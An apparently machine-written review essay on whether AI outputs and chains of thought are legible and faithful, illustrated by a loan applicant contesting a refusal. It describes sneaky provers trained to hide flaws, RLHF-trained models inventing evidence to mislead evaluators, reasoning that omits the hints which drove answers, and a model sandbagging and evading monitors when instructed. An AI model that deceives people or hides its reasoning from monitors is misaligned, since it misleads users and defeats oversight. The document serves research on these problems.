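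A system's output can be legible even if the system is not transparent in any other way. Suppose a neural network reads the courier's bank statements and reports that she missed payments on her old van in March, June and July. She can check the dates against her own copies in five minutes, even if nobody can say how the network found them, its makers don't understand its workings, and the bank keeps no records for an examiner.

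Now suppose the bank's software lists with each score the inputs that affected it most, and hers reads "variance of monthly inflows: minus 38 points". The score is now explainable, and the explanation may be accurate, but she can't tell from it whether the score is wrong. The model may still be too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole, and the bank may not let outsiders examine it.

A six-line scorecard that any clerk could apply by hand is interpretable. But if the bank deletes each applicant's details after scoring, sends out only the total and admits no examiners, then neither the courier nor anyone else can reconstruct how she got 540 points.

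Another bank might use an opaque model but keep every application and let an examiner test the model with invented applicants. The examiner could find that the model refuses people in one postcode twice as often as people in the next postcode with the same income. But neither the examiner nor the bank could explain any particular refusal. The Singapore principles sensibly list legibility and auditability separately.

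Kirchner and colleagues regard explainability and legibility as complementary, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That ranking suits arithmetic better than lending. If the bank's refusal is partly a matter of judgement, the courier may have nothing to check it against, and may be able to contest it only with an account of how the bank reached it.

### Legible to whom

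Whether an output is legible depends on the reader. If the bank's model gives the courier's debt-service ratio as 0.45, the loan officer can understand it, but the courier can't until somebody explains that it means her loan repayments divided by her income. She may then be better able to check the figure than the officer, who has only the form, because she knows what she repays each month.

Legibility also depends on how much time the reader has. Someone might find the error in a two-page calculation in an hour but miss it in a minute. The meaning of legibility varies by task. In robotics, a movement is legible if onlookers can tell from it what the robot intends to do. In programming, legibility can mean that a reader is able to trace what the code does, find its bugs or summarise its purpose. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people judged solutions to maths problems under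 a time limit, and they describe this as only one of many possible measures.

### Completeness and soundness

To train a model for legibility, a developer needs a version of it that a computer can measure. Kirchner and colleagues call theirs checkability, and they put a second, smaller program in the reader's place. A model called the prover writes a solution to a problem, including a final answer. The smaller model, called the verifier, gives the solution a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. The prover's output is checkable if two conditions hold:

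- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, and for every prover of the same kind as the helpful one, the verifier gives any incorrect solution a score of 0.

A verifier could easily meet its part of either condition alone. For example, a complaints clerk could avoid turning away honest applicants by believing every letter, or avoid being fooled by believing none. It is harder to accept the honest letters while rejecting the dishonest ones. A good prover makes this easier by writing in a way that a dishonest prover cannot imitate without revealing its dishonesty.

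The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker tests the claims of a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Soundness here covers only provers in the same family as the helpful one, because the researchers wanted to know whether one system could trust another of a given size, design and training. It does not protect against a larger model or a bank employee who edits the output.

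No person or neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that accepted most of the prover's correct solutions and few incorrect ones.

They turned the two conditions into a game, adapting one from 2021. The verifier is rewarded more the better it separates right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is rewarded most for convincing solutions that are correct when it plays a helpful role, and incorrect when it plays a sneaky one. The verifier moves first, and the prover then makes its best reply. The game reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium when neither can gain by changing its strategy.

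Kirchner and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold, provided that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Soundness must hold at equilibrium because otherwise the verifier would give some wrong solution a score above 0, and the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution.

Real language models can't compute every possible function, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, a later paper, also claims to show that the 2021 protocol has important theoretical limitations. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on the researchers' experiments.

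### One round of the game

The researchers used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The prover had received about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Both models had then trained briefly on mathematics written by people. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, plus others generated by ChatGPT. Half went to the verifier and half to the prover, so the two never trained on the same problem.

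Each round starts with training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds. The verifier learns to score a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem.

The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover. For each problem, the prover receives one of two sets of instructions at random. In the helpful role, it has to explain the solution in detail. In the sneaky role, it also has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, without pointing it out. The prover writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier scores them on a scale with no upper or lower limit, unlike the one in the theory. The software subtracts the batch's average from each score, so a positive result means the solution was more convincing than average.

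In the main version of the reward, a solution that scores zero or less gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above zero gets its score if it suits the role, and the negative of its score if it doesn't. Suppose a batch has scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −2.5, which average zero, and that the first solution is correct and the second is incorrect.

| Verifier's score | Correct? | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
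|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Yes | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.0 | No | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | Either | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −2.5 | Either | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Reinforcement learning then makes the prover more likely to write solutions like those that earned high rewards. The third solution might be flawless, but it earns no more reward than nonsense would because the verifier rated it unconvincing. This pushes the helpful prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow.

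The rule can also penalise a correct solution more than an incorrect one. In the helpful role, an incorrect solution with a score of 0.3 loses only 0.3, while a correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing loses 1. The researchers chose to put convincingness before correctness, although this departs from their theory, because training went better that way. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into recognisably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics.

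At the end of the round, the new solutions join the verifier's training examples. Both models then restart from their original state, so only the examples change between rounds. The next verifier trains on the incorrect solutions that the last one accepted, so the sneaky prover has to find a different way to get incorrect solutions accepted.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the tricks changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. One from the third round makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, or 15, and then correctly multiplies by 5 to get 75 for her father. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the second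 error, which comes from misreading the question.

### What people could check

The researchers first trained a prover only to produce correct answers. It became much more accurate, but it began working through each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

To test how this affected human readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and received no feedback on their judgments. The researchers told them in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything and that this was deliberate.

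The researchers collected 15,983 judgements. They discarded the judgements of four contractors whose results looked like guessing, and left out problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

After the model was trained for correctness alone, the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. OpenAI states that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The paper plots their accuracy on a scale marked from 65 to 85 per cent but does not give the exact values. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

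Over successive rounds of the game, by contrast, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the prover's solutions were as legible as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than that model, though its improvement was about half of what training for correctness alone produced.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to fool them, using three rewards, and these attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. Smaller verifiers were less resistant.

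It is less clear whether people became harder to fool. According to the paper's abstract, human accuracy fell on the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which would mean that tricks developed against a small model also work on people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They could have improved with practice or grown tired, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

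The main study therefore shows that people got better at telling the helpful prover's correct solutions from its unintended mistakes. It did not test them on solutions written to deceive, and the pilot cannot show whether they got better at catching those. A test on deceptive solutions would matter more to someone who suspects a bank of hiding something.

### Training on people's approval

One reason to train a model against a small program, instead of having people grade its answers, is that a model trained on people's grades may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers already use, carries this risk too. Its grades come from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings, like the one OpenAI used to make GPT-3 less toxic.

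*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

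In the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of users on a public website that compares chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also accepted a larger share of wrong outputs. In the reading task, this share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the first reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the second. In programming, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The evaluators took at least as much trouble as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained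 model.

The trained reading model invented evidence that people found more believable, including statistics. Its arguments were also more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easier to notice.

Wen and colleagues then rewarded models for true correctness instead. When these models were wrong, they misled people much less often. In the reading task, their arguments were generally unconvincing, and the evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A courier who can't understand a letter at least knows she needs help, but she has no reason to look further if a wrong letter convinces her.

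The size of these effects is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so training on those examples could only make the answers sound more correct.

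Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full stories and a newer model, which they also prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. This suggests the missing text was not the only cause of that pattern. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

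*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. Wen and colleagues said that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people without time to check a long document. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that the line between intended and unintended behaviour was debatable.

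The critics make the stronger case about ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally want both models to see the text in question. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how misleading a typical chatbot is. But real people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They also doubt that the cuts explain most of the programming result.

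In the faulty set-up, the reward model received an argument without the story behind it, much as the courier might receive a letter about her finances without the file it describes. If a bank trained a model to write refusal letters and rewarded it when applicants didn't complain, it would encourage letters that sound right to people who can't check them.

### The legibility tax

The game avoids this by using known answers to separate convincing solutions that are right from those that are wrong, but it lowers the prover's accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the OpenAI prover trained in the game at about 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for the one trained for correctness alone.

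Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors readers catch and whether anyone corrects them. Of 100 answers, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong and the more legible one gets 40 wrong. If readers catch half of the first model's errors, they miss 10. Readers of the second model would have to catch three-quarters of its errors to miss only 10. If nobody corrects the errors that readers catch, the legible model leaves twice as many people with a wrong answer.

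Making output legible may not inherently reduce accuracy. In the OpenAI experiment, the prover's reasoning and its explanation were the same text, so simplifying the explanation could also have made the reasoning worse. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the lost accuracy may be too pessimistic for this reason, and they suggest training a second model to turn the first one's reasoning into something people can check.

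Kim and Lee, of KAIST in South Korea, built a version of this. They first train a solver for correctness alone. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that can be checked, and has to keep the solver's final answer. A second, "sneaky" translator tries to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and a small verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, whether or not the reasons it gives are the solver's real ones.

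Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness, which originally required the prover to be right about every problem. They require only that the verifier accept the translator's output whenever the answer is correct, since a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and get others wrong. They prove that the equilibria of their game correspond to translators that are checkable in this sense and keep the solver's answers.

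They tested the method on grade-school mathematics with much smaller models than OpenAI's. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, up from 9.6 per cent before training. Adding the translator to make the output legible barely reduced accuracy, to 56.9 per cent. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3 per cent.

The new method's advantage is probably smaller than that last figure suggests. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original game and stopped it at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also note that their prover in that game could not reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

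The 56.9 per cent is also less surprising than it looks, because the instructions give the translator the solver's answer to put at the end. The translator is unlikely to be less accurate than the solver unless it ignores them. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no human study to test this. They observe that the outputs became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

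One of their examples shows that a shorter solution is not always more legible. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution lists 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

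Wrong answers from the solver pose a harder problem. The solver failed on 43 per cent of the test problems, and the translator had to write up those answers too. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. The training reward only partly discourages this. When the solver is wrong, the penalty for a translation that is more convincing than average rises with how convincing it is, but a translation that is less convincing than average is penalised even more. At a bank, such a translator would turn the scoring model's mistakes into well-organised letters, and the courier would need the letter to be plain enough to show the mistake.

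### From contractors to claimants

The contractors in the OpenAI study had 45 seconds to judge invented stories about other people. The courier may have weeks, and she knows her own income and when she had her operation. If a model misread her application the way the sneaky prover misread Shawna's age, she might spot the mistake faster than an expert would.

On the other hand, the contractors knew what they were looking for. They judged a mix of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed anyone who seemed to be guessing. A bank can't remove applicants who find its letters confusing, and they are the people who most need legible ones. The courier would also badly want the decision to be wrong, which could make her reject a sound reason as easily as it could help her find a faulty one.

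The size of the verifier also matters. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with empty sentences about defining useful concepts. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but they suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check some things at all. The same could be true of some human readers, who would then need an adviser as well as a clear letter. A bank's applicants presumably vary a great deal in what they can check, so a model trained against a single verifier might write letters that the loan officer can follow but the courier can't.

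Some decisions can't be explained in words that anyone could check. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of face recognition, which people do easily but can't justify to one another. If a border camera failed to match a traveller's face with her passport, she would learn little from a paragraph about the shape of her jaw.

The need for known answers is a greater obstacle in lending. Every problem in the OpenAI experiment had a known correct answer, which the software used to assign rewards. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the answers are missing for the applicants who have the most reason to complain. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where answers are hard to obtain. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but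 they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

Some parts of a loan decision have known answers. A bank could check whether a model added up an applicant's income correctly, read the dates on a medical letter correctly, or applied the bank's own threshold. It could then train the model to set out those steps so that mistakes are visible. How much weight to give four months of illness would remain a matter of judgement. To test whether this training helps applicants, researchers could give them letters about their own cases, plant errors in some of the letters, and count how many of the errors they catch.

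## Stated reasoning: whether it is the real reason and whether lay readers can follow it

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, in a text known as a chain of thought. A bank could keep that text on file or send it to the applicant. The text can serve as the account that a forum needs only if its reader can follow it and it is faithful, meaning that the stated reason actually produced the output.

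An explanation can give the real reason for a decision without being clear to lay readers, and vice versa. Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess the courier's application, and the model rejects it because she had no income for four months. If a one-page letter gives her that reason, she can contest the actual basis for the decision by sending in a note from the hospital, and the bank can decide whether an operation should count against her.

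The bank might instead send her thirty pages of the model's working, with the gap in her income mentioned on page 22 between two abandoned calculations. The pages give the real reason, but she is unlikely to find it. She can still hold the bank to account if someone with time and training, such as a debt adviser or an ombudsman, reads them for her.

A one-page letter that blames the refusal on her van repayments would do more damage. She pays off the van and applies again, and the model refuses her again because the four months are still on her record. If she complains, the ombudsman examines her repayments and may find that they justified a refusal. Everyone goes through the stages of accountability while considering the wrong reason for the refusal, and nobody has grounds to suspect it.

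She would not understand thirty pages about the van, though she would at least know that she hadn't understood them. An adviser who worked through them would form the same false belief that the short letter gives, but would take longer to do so.

The false letter would matter less if the bank had to honor its stated reason and lend to the courier once she paid off the van. Human decision-makers also give reasons other than their real ones, and institutions often hold them to the reasons they gave. But such a rule would help only the courier. The model would still mark down other people who had been ill, and nobody would know to correct it.

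### Planting a reason and looking for it

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers supply one by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applies this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises those results and repeats the test on twelve models that anyone can download.

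The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose it picks B. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it credits the hint. The faithfulness rate is a simple ratio:

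faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

Both studies used six kinds of hint, including the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer explanation is more honest. The Anthropic team also studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

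Young's rates are much higher. They run from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and average 69.7 per cent over 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young thinks the gap reflects blunter hints, a more generous judge and perhaps an update to the model.

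The score clearly depends on the judge. Young also scored the cases with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models. With that method, the average was 82.6 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. No people labelled the cases, so it is hard to tell which method is more accurate. A bank that advertised its model as 90 per cent faithful would tell applicants very little unless it also published the hints and the judge it used.

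The differences between hints may be more useful to a reader than the averages. Models credited the unauthorised answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent. If the courier's file shows that the bank's model has refused her before, the model might refuse her again because of that but give other reasons.

### From planted hints to ordinary decisions

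A hint test plants a single known cue, unlike a loan file, which contains hundreds of unknown ones. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method of training models to reason more faithfully, makes the hint test stricter. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, and its hints are always wrong. The questions are also open-ended, so the model can't reach the hinted answer by luck. These controls make it more certain that the hint caused the change in the model's answer, but the test still relies on a planted hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that every such measure is tied to particular tasks, and that improving one measure through training may not improve another.

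Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer comes with its own reasoning, so a person who sees only one answer can't notice the contradiction. The courier likewise sees only her own letter, but an auditor could submit two invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the reasons.

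The written reasoning may also come too late to matter. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple detectors read a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. In predicting whether the model would use a hint, the detectors were as accurate as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. This suggests that the hint's influence was there from the start, though it doesn't prove that the model had already settled on its answer.

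Stated reasoning is more trustworthy for problems that take work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, although models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model that has to add up twelve months of the courier's income probably relies on its written sums. A paragraph on whether she seems a reliable borrower deserves more suspicion, because the model may not need it to reach its view.

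### Reasons that never reach the answer

The tests so far examined the chain of thought, but most people read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which one of the same twelve models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

Words mentioning the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. They hardly ever appeared only in the answer. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, though its reasoning did so 93 per cent of the time.

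Keyword counts somewhat exaggerate this gap. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so it is more likely than a short answer to contain a word such as "source" or "evaluation" by accident. The questions were also multiple choice, with four options, so the models had little occasion to explain their answers. Young suspects that the gap comes from training that rewards only the final answer, and does not think it shows an intention to deceive.

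Even if the true figure is half as large, it affects who can hold the bank to account. The courier receives the answer, but the bank, if it keeps the chain of thought, may also have a record of something her letter leaves out, her four months without income. An ombudsman who asked only for a copy of the letter would miss that detail.

### Astra and the people who read on others' behalf

Developers already run programs that read chains of thought and look for misconduct. A model's monitorability is how well such a program can detect a given behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published as the model's release began on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the technical document released with the model calls this "a substantial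 decrease".

OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes avoided being caught on sabotage tasks. These findings are more credible because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing them.

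OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A bank would not normally tell its lending model to hide its reasons, so these results are weak evidence about the courier's letter. They matter more for auditing, because if a model can leave a damaging consideration out of its reasoning, a clean record does not show that the consideration played no part. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

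Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its work without writing anything down. Several outside experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

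### Whether a weaker reader can use the reasoning

Even a faithful chain of thought is no use to someone who can't follow it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used small language models as readers, because testing people on thousands of texts is slow and expensive. They collected 84,396 chains of thought, or traces, from twelve downloadable models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

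Their measure, transfer utility, is how much part of a strong model's trace helps a weak model finish the problem. They take a trace that led to a correct answer and show the weak model progressively longer portions of it, from the opening to the whole. The weak model continues from each portion and gives an answer. For each portion, they average accuracy over many problems and two weak models. Transfer utility is the mean of these averages across all portions.

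Suppose the researchers used only five portions of each trace: the first 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. If the weak models got 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the answers right, the transfer utility would be 50 per cent. Another strong model might skip steps that the weak models need, so that they scored 10 per cent on each of the first four portions and 90 per cent on the full trace. Its transfer utility would be 26 per cent, even though both strong models' traces end with the right answer.

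A trace that gave the answer in its first sentence would score very well on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues therefore compute a second measure, which records where in each trace the weak model first gets the answer right and gives higher scores when those points are spread evenly. They also recalculated the rankings using only the parts of traces before the correct answer appears, and the order changed fairly little.

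The comparison covers only problems that all twelve models solved. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

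According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, and roughly true of Magistral-Small, which writes some of the shortest traces. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate model, ranks first, and the model with the shortest traces ranks in the middle. Across all the models, higher accuracy tends to go with lower transfer utility, but the correlation is −0.39 and there are many exceptions. Transfer utility correlates more strongly with trace length, at 0.68, and long traces help weak readers more.

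Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether a trace was right or wrong, which is closer to what the courier has to do. In mathematics, the small models did this better with traces from models that had high transfer utility. In logic, they raised fewer false alarms with those traces but caught no more errors. In science, transfer utility made no difference once the researchers allowed for length, probably because a small model that doesn't know the facts can't recover them from the reasoning. The courier is better placed than those small models because she knows the facts about herself.

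The study had no human participants, and its results with small models may not carry over to people, who can tire of reading a trace several thousand words long. Current training also does not seem to encourage helpful traces. Three reward models scored the traces, and their scores had almost no relation to transfer utility after controlling for correctness. A developer who wanted reasoning that weaker readers can use would have to train for it separately, as the prover-verifier game does.

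### Reorganising the reasoning for people

If a long trace puts readers off, a developer could present it differently. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a second language model sorts the steps of a trace into four phases, such as exploring a first solution and checking it, and writes a short summary of each. The reader sees either four blocks or a timeline, and can click through to the original words.

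Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. The problems were an arithmetic problem about hair clips, a question about a medieval war and a logic puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 generated all the traces. Participants had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, estimate how much of the trace was checking, and judge whether the answer was correct.

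Their summaries were better with either display, with a median score of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.0 for the plain text. With the blocks, the median score for mental and physical effort fell from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100. Seventeen of the eighteen preferred one of the displays, and one compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". Unsurprisingly, the largest improvement was in estimating the share of checking, since the displays showed it. The typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3.

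The displays did not make participants faster or better at judging whether the answer was correct. With the plain text, 17 of 18 participants judged it correctly, compared with 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to solve without help, so the study was unlikely to find an improvement. Eleven of the participants came from computer science or engineering. ReTrace seems to help people see what a model did, but it is still unclear whether it would help them catch a mistake.

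For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 explain correct answers in six formats, planted a single error in some of the explanations, and asked 50 people at an American university to find it. One format was ordinary step-by-step text, another set out a plan and then carried it out, and a third broke the problem into smaller questions.

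People found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time in the ordinary text but 57.1 per cent of the time in the format with a plan. They also saw errors in correct explanations more often when there was a plan (19.2 per cent against 7.7). Yet slightly more people chose the plan as their favourite (13 against 11). When the explanation broke the problem into smaller questions, people found the faulty step 90.5 per cent of the time but raised the most false alarms.

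These percentages come from at most fifty attempts per format, because each participant looked for an error in each format only once, and some of those attempts were on explanations without an error. The formats also differed in length and wording. Still, the study gives a good reason not to choose the layout of a refusal letter by asking applicants which one they like.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

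Users of the best-known commercial models can't apply any of this to the original reasoning, because they don't see it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead. Roytburg and colleagues left the commercial models out of their study for this reason.

A summary can be much easier to read than the full trace, but summarising is another step at which the real reason can be lost. Suppose the courier's four months without income appear in the trace in 70 per cent of the cases where they decided the matter, and 80 per cent of those mentions are kept in the summary. Only 56 per cent of the summaries in those cases would then include the real reason. A reader of the summary could not tell whether the reason was absent from the trace or lost in summarising, and might not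 suspect that anything was missing.

The same applies to ReTrace, whose summaries also come from a language model, though its readers can click through to the original steps. Commercial developers could give an auditor or an ombudsman access to these steps without showing them to every user. The courier would then get the summary, and the auditor or ombudsman could check it against the steps.

### Explanations that persuade

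People seem to be poor at noticing when an explanation is not the real one. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

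Palod and colleagues recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers, and the other four also saw either the raw traces, summaries of the traces, arguments that the answers were right, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments afterward.

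| What people saw | Right answers accepted (per cent) | Wrong answers accepted (per cent) | Correct judgements (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table does not really support this for traces. People who read traces accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The one-sided argument did raise the acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than four percentage points. The advantage of hearing both sides is also small, at about seven points.

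The table shows that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they read. If the courier relied on her letter as much as these participants relied on the explanations, even a full account of the model's reasoning would barely help her spot a wrong refusal.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83 per cent of ratings positive, although the model that wrote them had no part in producing the answer. Raw traces did worst, at 56.5 per cent. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly; when they did not, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Feeling that they understood was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right, though some participants may have called a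 trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

This makes the clear letter about the courier's van more worrying. If a bank tested its letters by asking applicants whether they now understood the decision, it would probably choose explanations written afterwards to justify the decision over accounts of how the model actually reached it.

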